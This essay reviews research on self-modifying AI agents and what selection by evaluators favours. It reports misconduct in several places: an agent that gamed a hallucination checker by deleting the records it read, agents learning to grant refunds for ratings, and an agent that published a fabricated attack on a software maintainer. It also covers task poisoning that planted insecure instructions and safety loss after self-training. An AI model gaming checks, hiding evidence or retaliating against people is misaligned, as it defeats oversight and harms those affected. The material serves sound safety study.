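Each agent is a folder of Python code built around a language model whose weights never change. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which could only overwrite a whole file. The tasks came from two public benchmarks, SWE-bench (fixing reported faults in real Python projects) and Polyglot (writing programs in several languages). Hidden tests check whether each solution works.

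The system starts with this one agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks parents from the *archive*, the collection of all working agents so far.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well.
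4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and have few offspring. An agent with score α and *n* working children has the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

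| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |

B is the likeliest parent although A scores higher, and even C gets a turn about one time in six.

A new agent does not have to beat its parent to stay in the archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. Purifying selection is harsher, since it tends to remove variants that do even slightly worse. The archive excludes only agents that can no longer edit code, which was about half the new agents on SWE-bench. An agent that had become careless about something the tests don't measure would therefore remain available as a parent.

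### What eighty rounds achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%, and 38% of a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, up from 14%. On the full Polyglot benchmark the rise was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are dated, since the SWE-bench agents ran on a 2024 model, and Zhang and colleagues note that newer models allow simpler scaffolds on such benchmarks. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

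Most of the edits were ordinary engineering. The agents gave themselves an editing tool that could show selected lines and replace a single passage. They also began attempting each task several times and having a model choose the best attempt. These improvements helped with other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of a larger set of SWE-bench tasks, and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

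The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In one comparison, the first agent wrote every new version, so better coding skill could not help with later edits. In another, they removed the archive, and each working agent replaced the one before it. In a third, they kept the archive but always chose the top scorer as the parent.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
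|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50% | 38% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| First agent writes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

Removing the archive did the most damage, because an edit that made an agent worse at editing then became the starting point for every later edit. The archive keeps other, undamaged versions of the agent, which the furniture seller's assistant lacks because it edits its only copy.

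### Making the editing procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on a prompt, written by its designers, that tells a model how to find the next improvement. It also depends on its tasks being coding tasks. Rewriting itself is a coding task too, so an agent that gets better at its tasks should also get better at improving itself. An agent that writes poetry, or one that calms customers like the furniture seller's assistant, would not become a better programmer by getting better at its job.

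Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both limits in *Hyperagents*. Jenny Zhang led both projects. A *hyperagent* is a single program made up of a *task agent*, which does the job, and a *meta agent*, which rewrites the program and can also rewrite itself. The meta agent is initially told little more than to modify any part of the code.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the earlier system had. The team also tried them on two tasks far from ordinary coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing the rewards that train a simulated four-legged robot. On papers held back for testing, the best hyperagents predicted a median of 71% of decisions correctly across five runs. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0%. A version whose prompt the researchers had adapted by hand reached 59%, and its difference from the hyperagents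 could be chance. Random guessing would get about half the decisions right, but the first agent did not give its answers in the required form, so part of the improvement was learning to do that.

The researchers then tested whether a hyperagent's skill at improving programs carries over to a new subject. They took hyperagents evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and had them grade solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. For 50 rounds, the meta agent could rewrite the task agent but stayed fixed itself. To separate the effects of the two parts, the researchers also transferred each one alone, resetting the other to its original state.

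| What they transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.630 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Neither | 0.0 |

The meta agent accounted for nearly all the benefit. It had acquired methods that help with any subject, such as recording the score of every version and keeping notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note from the paper-review runs, an early version was too harsh, and a later correction made its successor accept 94% of papers.

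The transferred skill may mainly save time. In longer runs of 200 rounds, in which the meta agents could keep changing, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment measured capabilities and did not test whether a value would carry over in the same way.

### Which parts stay fixed

Making the meta agent editable still leaves a good deal that the agents cannot touch.

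| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes edits | Fixed | Editable |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one trial |

The two papers give different reasons for these limits. In the first, the team kept the search procedure fixed to save computing power. In the second, the limits were meant to improve safety, make runs comparable and prevent agents from gaming their evaluation. Zhang and colleagues add that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if only its hardware, and they leave moving that boundary outwards to future work.

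In a preliminary trial, the researchers let the newest agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random selection. In every run, the agents soon replaced it with a known method that adds a bonus for parents that have had few children. The average test score on papers and robots was 0.428 when selection stayed random, 0.491 when agents could edit the rule, and 0.532 with the rule the researchers had designed, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

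In both systems, the objective is outside the agent. An agent's code need not define high benchmark scores as good, because the scoring program determines which agents are likely to have descendants. Two agents with equal scores and the same number of children are equally likely to become parents, whatever made them solve the tasks. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly treats the agents' code and the archive as the part that changes, and the model and the evaluation feedback as outside resources.

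The evaluator is therefore a conserved core, and unlike the core of an animal cell, it contains something close to a goal. That goal is the designers', and the agents are known to share it only to the extent that the tests can measure. The frozen model is also conserved. If its training gave it a tendency towards honesty, every version of the agent starts with it, though an edited prompt can steer the model away from it.

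Later systems differ on how much of the evaluator to keep fixed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps the archive and the benchmark but supplies more evidence for each edit, for instance by comparing how agents from different lineages handled the same task. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) improves its evaluators along with its agents. With a fixed evaluator, agents may come to solve nearly every task, so that their scores no longer distinguish them, and they may learn to exploit the evaluator's biases. The system adopts a new evaluator only after checking it against a standard of correct results that no evaluator controls. This standard is the part that stays fixed.

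A standard of this kind seems necessary. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that revises its own criteria can report higher scores merely because it has changed what it measures. If the assistant could edit the owner's tests, it could raise its honesty score by removing the customers it tends to mislead from those tests.

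### A perfect score from missing records

An agent can also defeat an evaluator it cannot edit. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes produced false reports of using a tool, such as a report that a set of tests had all passed when it had run nothing. A checking program searched each agent's records for signs of this and gave a score of up to 2.

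Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by addressing the fault itself, which was inventing tool use that had never happened. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits, but still had the fault. It had removed the records that the checking program relied on, although its instructions told it to leave them alone, so the program found no invented tool use.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-editing. They found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the code, so hiding it helped, but it did not prevent the perfect score.

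It is hard to say whether the model intended to cheat. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, so the edit may have been a clumsy attempt to tidy up. The motive makes no difference to the archive, because the score was the same either way. Everitt and colleagues worried about a chess program that would alter the board software to count more wins. A system that selects by score can produce the same result even if no agent intends it.

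The evaluator was unchanged, but it relied on records produced by the agent's own code, so part of the measurement system was inside the agent. The furniture seller would have this problem if her tests counted misleading emails in a log that the assistant writes. A version that stopped logging some of them would look more honest. She would do better to use copies from the mail server, which the assistant does not control.

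Faults can also enter through the test tasks. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who contaminated the tasks that hyperagents learned from. The meta agent then wrote a standing instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. Selection removes a harmful trait only if the trait lowers the score, and an insecure program can still give the right answer. Fixing the tests therefore might not fix the assistant. The owner would also have to look for changes the bad tests had caused, or go back to a version from before them.

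The archive makes that second course possible because it keeps earlier agents and records how each one came from its parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments also ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits, and the researchers monitored changes to the code. For more capable systems, the paper considers writing principles of conduct into the agents from the start. It says the difficulty would be making the system keep those principles, and suggests exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

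They have not built a part that combines a protected module with an evaluator. Such a part could stop an agent during its work, whereas a benchmark only scores what the agent has done. It would still need its own evidence, because a module that read the same records as the checking program would have found no reason to stop the agent.

### What selection by an evaluator favours

Mutations in DNA are usually small, random and roughly reversible, since a changed letter can change back. By contrast, a self-editing agent designs its successor, may alter most of the program at once, and will hardly ever return to an earlier design by accident. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) analyzes how selection works under these conditions.

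The model is an infinite tree with a program at each branching point. Each program determines which successors it is likely to propose. People decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, which Harris calls the program's *fitness*. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents play roughly this role.

In biology, a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930 says that average fitness cannot fall if there is no mutation. In each generation it rises by

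variance of fitness / average fitness

Suppose half a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. Small random mutations complicate this, because most are harmful. A very fit type may lose to a less fit one if the fitter type's mutated offspring do much worse, and experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

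Fisher's guarantee does not hold for programs that redesign themselves, because each program could design a slightly worse successor until fitness approached zero. Harris shows that long-term success depends on how a program's whole line of descendants grows. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After three generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 and B's by 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. From then on, B's line doubles every generation while A's stays the same size. An evaluator that scored only present fitness would have selected A. The transfer experiment with hyperagents is a practical example, since the part that designs successors mattered most there.

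Harris finds that fitness does rise reliably if every program has at least some fixed chance, say 5%, of producing a *locked copy* of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average approaches the highest value that any line of designs can reach, and locked copies eventually take over. An archive similarly keeps good versions available, although the agents in the two coding systems do not reproduce unchanged.

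Locking the evaluator preserves whatever criterion earns programs computing power, which may differ from what people want. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving the human evaluators, and a program can pass on either trait without the other. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, average fitness approaches 12, so both traits approach their maximum. Even a slight advantage is enough for deception to spread. If it makes one line grow 5% faster per generation than an equally capable honest line, the deceptive line's size relative to the honest one will increase 131-fold over 100 generations (1.05¹⁰⁰).

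Harris provisionally advises allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, but Harris accepts that programs could still exploit the criteria. The agent with the missing records exploited a score that involved no human opinion. Objective criteria may also be hard to find for the values an owner cares about most. The furniture seller can check automatically whether a table arrived on the promised day, but deciding whether "only two left" misleads a customer takes judgement.

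High average fitness may not be enough for safety either, since a single badly behaved program might cause a catastrophe even if nearly all the others score close to the maximum.

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, combine their code or respond to how people behave, and they design successors without regard to the rest of the population. The last assumption already fails for Hyperagents, because the meta agent can read the code and scores of every earlier agent before writing the next one. An agent with that information could work out what the evaluator rewards and design for it directly, so weaknesses in the evaluator would probably matter sooner than they do in the model.

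## Agents that edit their own prompts, character files and memory

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents score every new version of an agent on tasks that the agents cannot change. The furniture seller's assistant can reword its prompt in the middle of a working day, and the new wording isn't tested unless the owner arranges it. She can easily restore the old prompt, but if the assistant has learned from its work under the new one, its old behaviour may not return.

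### Five layers that change at different speeds

In a framework from April 2026, Tallam sorts the changeable parts of such an agent into five layers. Pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, supplies most of its knowledge and skill. Post-training alignment shapes its manners and limits, such as which requests it refuses. The self-narrative is the text, including prompts and character files, that describes who the agent is and how it should act. Memory holds what the agent has saved from earlier sessions. The fifth layer consists of changes to the weights that the agent's own activity causes after release.

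Tallam's *governance load* is a rough score for how hard a layer is to keep under control:

```
load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)
```

Each input runs from 0 to 1, and the 0.05 keeps the load finite when a layer's visibility is 0. For memory, Tallam assumes a rate of change of 0.70, an influence on later behaviour of 0.80, a reversibility of 0.35 and a visibility of 0.55. The load is 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05), or about 0.61.

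| Layer | Example in the furniture business | Rate of change | Visibility | Reversibility | Influence | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Knowing what oak is | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | A trained reluctance to lie | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | "Do not mislead customers" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Memory | A note that a customer dislikes vague dates | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
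| Weight changes | A training run on last month's emails | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these inputs to illustrate the formula and did not measure them, so the ranking is a judgement. The self-narrative changes fastest but has the lowest load, because people can read it and restore it. Memory is harder to oversee, because the owner can read every note in the folder without knowing how strongly each will affect the next email.

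The formula scores each layer separately, although Tallam expects the layers to affect one another. A character file influences what an agent saves to memory, and those memories may later become training data. Tallam calls this a *ratchet* because the longer a bad edit stays in the file, the more its effects spread beyond what restoring the file can undo.

### Restoring the file but not the memory

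Tallam tested this on a small scale with GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. The original self-description instructed the agent to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, while the edited one instructed it to be concise and decisive and to minimize caveats. In a training phase under the edited description, the agent received five kinds of request from users who wanted fast, confident answers and decided whether to save them to memory.

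The agent then gave advice on five tasks in which haste could do damage:

- whether to install a security patch that might break a large customer's system
- what to do about an odd payment request
- what to tell a customer about a possible data leak
- whether to sign a contract with one vague clause
- whether to release a barely tested software fix

A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7. Tallam compared four conditions, and in the last one restored the original description but kept the memory.

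| Condition | Description | Saved memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Kept | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Careful | Kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised the score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0, and restoring the description brought it down only to 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

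(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The thoroughness scores give an even larger share, (7.0 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 3.8), or about 0.94. The character file still contained the original text word for word, so inspecting only that file would not have shown that the agent mostly ignored it.

The experiment is too small to support either number with much precision. It used one family of models and five tasks, and the judge could see which description was active when it scored an answer. It also had no condition in which the agent collected memories under the *careful* description. The users in the training phase explicitly asked for speed, and one asked the agent to remember that the team cared more about speed than completeness. A careful agent might have saved the same requests and become just as hasty. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that memory can outweigh a character file, but weak evidence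 that editing the file caused the agent to save memories that made it hasty.

Either way, Tallam's 0.95 for the reversibility of the self-narrative looks too high. The figure makes sense for the text itself, but if reversibility meant how much of the old behaviour comes back, it would be 0.32 in this experiment, and the layer's load would rise from 0.02 to 0.32.

Suppose the furniture business's assistant rewrites its prompt in March to say "Give customers a firm answer." Over the next month it saves notes such as "Mrs Hill ordered at once when promised Friday." The owner notices the new line in April and deletes it, but the assistant keeps promising Friday delivery because it still reads the notes every morning. She could restore the whole folder from February, but she would lose a month of addresses, measurements and real preferences along with the bad lessons.

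Tallam recommends reviewing an agent as often as the deepest of its changing layers changes, and comparing its conduct with a saved baseline instead of approving edits one by one. Watching only the readable layer may make matters worse. If the owner rejects every major rewording of the prompt but never reads the notes, the changes that survive will be the ones in the notes.

### Models that write their own prompts

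An agent may also change its stated values by repeatedly rewording them, without relying on memory. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models, released between 2024 and late 2025, tools to write their own prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. In every round it read the current version, drafted a new one, tried the draft in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted the draft or declared itself finished. It also left a message for the next round explaining the changes.

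Stroganov gave the model one of three instructions: do as it liked, with no set goal; make itself happier; or make itself better, by its own definition of "better". The study ran each combination three times, for a total of 54 runs (6 × 3 × 3). Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction. Both Claude models stopped by themselves in all nine of their runs, after about three rounds on average, while GPT-4o stopped in one. The instruction did matter for some models. GPT-5.1, for example, always stopped when it had no goal and never when it was pursuing happiness. Across all models, 15 of 18 runs stopped without a goal, 9 of 18 under the happiness instruction and 7 of 18 under the improvement instruction. A technical limit cut off Grok-4's three improvement runs after 18 or 19 rounds, so those failures to stop are hard to interpret.

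Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to round 101, and it still had not finished. The prompt stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words, but its vocabulary kept changing. In round 50, for example, the model kept the same eight sections, replaced words such as "Enhanced" and "Adaptive" with "Unbounded" and "Dynamic", and described the result as a significant improvement in empathy and ethics.

The values in the prompts were more stable than the wording. Stroganov had a language model sort the values in the first and last prompt of every run. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs, usually from the first prompt. GPT-4o's long run kept this shared vocabulary to the end. No model without an assigned goal wrote itself a prompt that favoured deception or the pursuit of power.

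However, the models did add and remove individual terms. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped every word for at least one of four basic values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shortened prompt has no words for helpfulness or safety. The model was presumably still helpful, since it found no loss of ability in its own tests, but an owner could no longer learn that from reading the prompt.

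These values most likely come from the weights, which did not change. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers, though only slightly for Grok-4. Goertzel's test is whether a deleted value grows back, both as a sentence and as an influence on behaviour. The models began with no sentence about honesty and most soon wrote one, so they pass the first half of the test for values this general. A rule particular to one owner, such as checking every delivery date with the workshop, has no such source in the weights and would probably stay deleted.

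The study offers very little evidence on the second half of the test, because it measured mainly the content of prompts rather than the behaviour of models. Stroganov ran one test of behaviour, to check whether the edits improved anything. It covered the runs with the improvement instruction, except those of Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available. For a sample of edits, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one. The same model, following the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which was which. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped.

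| Model | Runs in which it stopped, out of 9 | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the wins for the Claude models came from the first edit, which replaced an empty prompt. GPT-5.1's edits more often made its answers worse, apparently because its prompts grew longer and its answers wordier. The models wrote 631 notes and explanations, and none of them mentions that a single test conversation might have gone well by luck.

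GPT-4o's 20 ties could mean that its edits changed nothing important, which is how Stroganov reads them. But a judge that always picked the answer it saw first would also produce 20 ties, and the judge here was GPT-4o. The judge also compared how well the answers served the request, so even a reliable verdict would not show whether the model had become less honest. With three runs for each combination and no outside standard, the study is best treated as preliminary, but it does give the owner a reason to distrust her assistant's own reports of progress.

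### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent with an editable character file harmed Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. An account belonging to the agent, called MJ Rathbun, offered a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who described the exchange at the time, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

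Shambaugh told the story in a series of posts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recounts that the attack ran to about 1,100 words and contained invented facts. The agent later published an apology. The account's public activity record shows 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that software was running the account, though a person could still have sent the software instructions during those hours.

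The rest depends heavily on the word of the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The operator said they ran the agent on OpenClaw with models from several companies, supervised it with replies of five to ten words, and neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. Nobody can check these claims. One sentence of the statement reads as if the operator admits telling the agent what to say, although the context suggests that they left out a "not".

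The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file. The agent had posted a copy too, identical except that it lacked the last several lines. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and "Don't stand down". It also contained a rule, in coarser words, against treating people badly. If the published file is the one the agent was using, its instructions included a rule that should have prevented the attack, alongside others that encouraged hitting back. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

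It is still not known who wrote the combative lines, which is the most important question for self-modification. Some contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read like a language model's output. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech had appeared or changed. Early on, the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and might have picked up ideas there. Shambaugh pointed out soon after the attack that both the operator and the agent could edit the file, so the agent could have redefined its own character.

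Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. The 75% includes both the possibility that the operator wrote the character file and the possibility that the agent gradually rewrote it, and Shambaugh thinks the truth lies somewhere in between. The case is therefore good evidence that a few lines of ordinary text can help produce serious misconduct, but only suggestive evidence that an agent's values drifted through its own edits.

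A dated history of the file might have settled the matter. Shambaugh publicly asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator published only a single version. The file included an instruction to inform the user of any change to it, but an agent that is changing its character may also stop following that instruction. The furniture seller could have a separate program copy the prompt after every edit and record whether she or the assistant made the change. This would cost her almost nothing, and she could tell which of them had written the values in the prompt.

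### Undoing an update and everything made from it

A version history lets the owner restore a file, but she may also need to remove whatever the assistant made from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, calls these products *descendants*. They can include summaries, search indexes, skills, workflow rules, permissions, saved plans and messages to other systems.

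Suppose a customer writes, "Your boss said I always get free delivery." The assistant saves this as a fact. In its monthly summary, it rewrites the fact as "Regular customers get free delivery", and a new pricing tool applies that rule to everyone who has ordered twice. When the owner deletes the first note, the summary and the tool do not change. A search for the customer's name would not find the tool, because nothing in it mentions her.

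Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish three results that a report of success may conflate. The owner might stop one wrong invoice, correct the note behind it, or correct the note and all its descendants. Only the third prevents the same mistake from returning by another route, and she can claim it only for the descendants she has found. If there are ten descendants and she has an independent 90% chance of finding each, her chance of finding them all is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

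They recommend isolating a suspect item and tracing what came from it before deleting anything, because deletion may destroy the evidence that leads to the rest. The owner would then test whether the old behaviour can still return. Her final report should list the places she checked and those she could not reach. Tracing is easier if the assistant records its sources from the start, for example by marking the pricing tool as based on the March summary.

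Some methods already cover part of the problem. Chen and colleagues describe SafeEvolve, which tracks the skills an agent has written for itself, narrows risky instructions and retires skills whose record becomes too poor. In tests, agents did not retrieve retired skills. This shows control over the skills themselves, but not over anything the agent had already made with them.

Prevention has produced better results. In a test called AuthMem-Bench, agents stored each memory with a label showing what authority it carried, and the system checked the label before the agent acted. Over 350 pairs of cases, the share of unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on authorised tasks was almost unchanged, at 39.7% before and 40.0% after. Noting the source in ordinary words helped less. With such labels, the furniture assistant could remember that a customer had claimed free delivery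 without treating the claim as the owner's decision.

These labels would not catch everything, because an agent can also learn bad habits from true and properly authorised experience. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that memories of harmless tasks can make agents less safe. The note about Mrs Hill is accurate and came from a genuine sale, but the assistant wrongly treated that one success as a reason to promise Fridays to other people.

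Locking the character file, or the top of a goal stack like Yang's, would leave all of these other routes open. Restoring a complete copy of the prompt, notes, tools and weights from before the bad edit would close most of them, but it would also erase everything useful the assistant had learned since. It would not recall emails already sent, either. If customers replied to an old promise of free delivery, the restored assistant would read their replies and might save the rule again. The owner would therefore have to let the assistant work for a while after the repair and then repeat her tests. Chen and colleagues found very little evidence for this kind of evaluation.

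## Agents that retrain their own weights, compared with agents that change their scaffold

When the furniture seller restores an old prompt or deletes a note, she can read what she is changing. After her assistant retrains its model on last month's emails, she has a file of billions of new numbers, and she cannot tell by reading them whether the assistant has become less honest. Ren and colleagues describe improvements to the model as slower and more lasting than improvements to the scaffold, which are easier to reverse. This may be a reason to keep values in the weights, out of reach of casual edits, but only if training the weights for some other purpose leaves the values unchanged.

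### How a model can retrain itself

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training material. They call a piece of this material a *self-edit*. To teach the model the contents of a short passage, SEAL works as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from it.
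2. For each self-edit, a program trains a copy of the model on the passage and those statements.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program picks the self-edit whose copy did best.
5. The program trains the original model to write more self-edits like that one.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passages. Training on the passages alone raised the score to only 33.5%. Adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of SEAL it reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

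When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. Erden and Faltings object to this kind of forgetting in neural networks. A habit of honesty could fade in the same way if none of the questions tested it.

Despite the name "self-adapting", the model controls only part of its own retraining. It chooses the training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the procedure that turns the data and settings into new weights stays fixed. People also supply the questions.

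Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did without human questions. Their model invents programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, while a Python interpreter runs the code to find the right answer. Apart from penalties for wrong or badly formatted responses, the model earns 1 for a correct solution. For inventing a puzzle it earns

1 − (share of its attempts that succeed)

or nothing if all its attempts succeed or all fail. A puzzle that it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, while one that it solves in seven earns only 0.125, so the model learns to set itself puzzles it can only just manage. This worked well. Average scores in coding and mathematics rose by 10.2 points for a coding model with 7 billion weights and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

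Training that uses Python to check a program's output does not test whether the program would hurt anyone. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a Llama model trained this way sometimes produced worrying reasoning, and they called for work on safer training.

### Safety scores after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how such training affects safety. They looked for *misevolution*, their term for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. For the model, they compared the published Absolute Zero models with the models they were trained from, using HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, which are collections of harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for malicious programs.

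| Model | HarmBench, safe answers | SALAD-Bench, safe answers | RedCode-Gen, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Every score fell, although the puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training themselves and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

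SEAgent, which operates a computer, trains on tasks it has recently failed. In tests, the share of risky tasks it carried out unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after this training. With phishing websites it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, but in one category, CAPTCHAs, it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

The Absolute Zero models were not very safe to begin with: even the best of them gave unsafe answers to 29.5% of the HarmBench requests. A model with more thorough safety training might lose less of its safety when it retrains itself, or it might lose more because it starts with more. Refusal is also only a rough measure of values. A model that has trained only on solving puzzles may refuse less simply because it has become more likely to attempt any task it is given.

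### Memory, tools and workflow

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, SE-Agent, work through a set of software bugs three times and write down strategies from its own attempts. They then gave it the 160 requests for harmful code in RedCode-Gen. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor fully succeeded on the remaining 25%.

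The researchers suspect that the agent relied too much on its past experience. But they compared an agent with notes to one without, so they cannot separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of filling the prompt with coding advice. An equally long piece of neutral text would have been a useful control.

In another experiment, seven leading models read hand-written records of past cases, which included the rating each action had received. Several, including GPT-5, followed the highly rated actions in more than 60% of cases, even though this went against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a medical assistant told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the records, none of the models did anything unsafe.

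In a longer simulation of customer service, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and soon began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. The test used only ten questions at a time, so the exact timing is unreliable, but a single misleading success seems to have been enough to change the agent's behavior. The furniture seller's assistant could learn to hand out vouchers just as suddenly.

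To test tool reuse, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive, and in the second it might reuse the tool on an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. The researchers did not have agents do the second task from scratch, so it is hard to say how much of the danger came from reuse.

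In another experiment, models were asked to turn copies of popular software projects into tools, and the copies contained hidden malicious code. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time. However, the models were told to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference, which partly excuses them for missing the malicious code. The experiment also measures carelessness with other people's software rather than a change in the agent.

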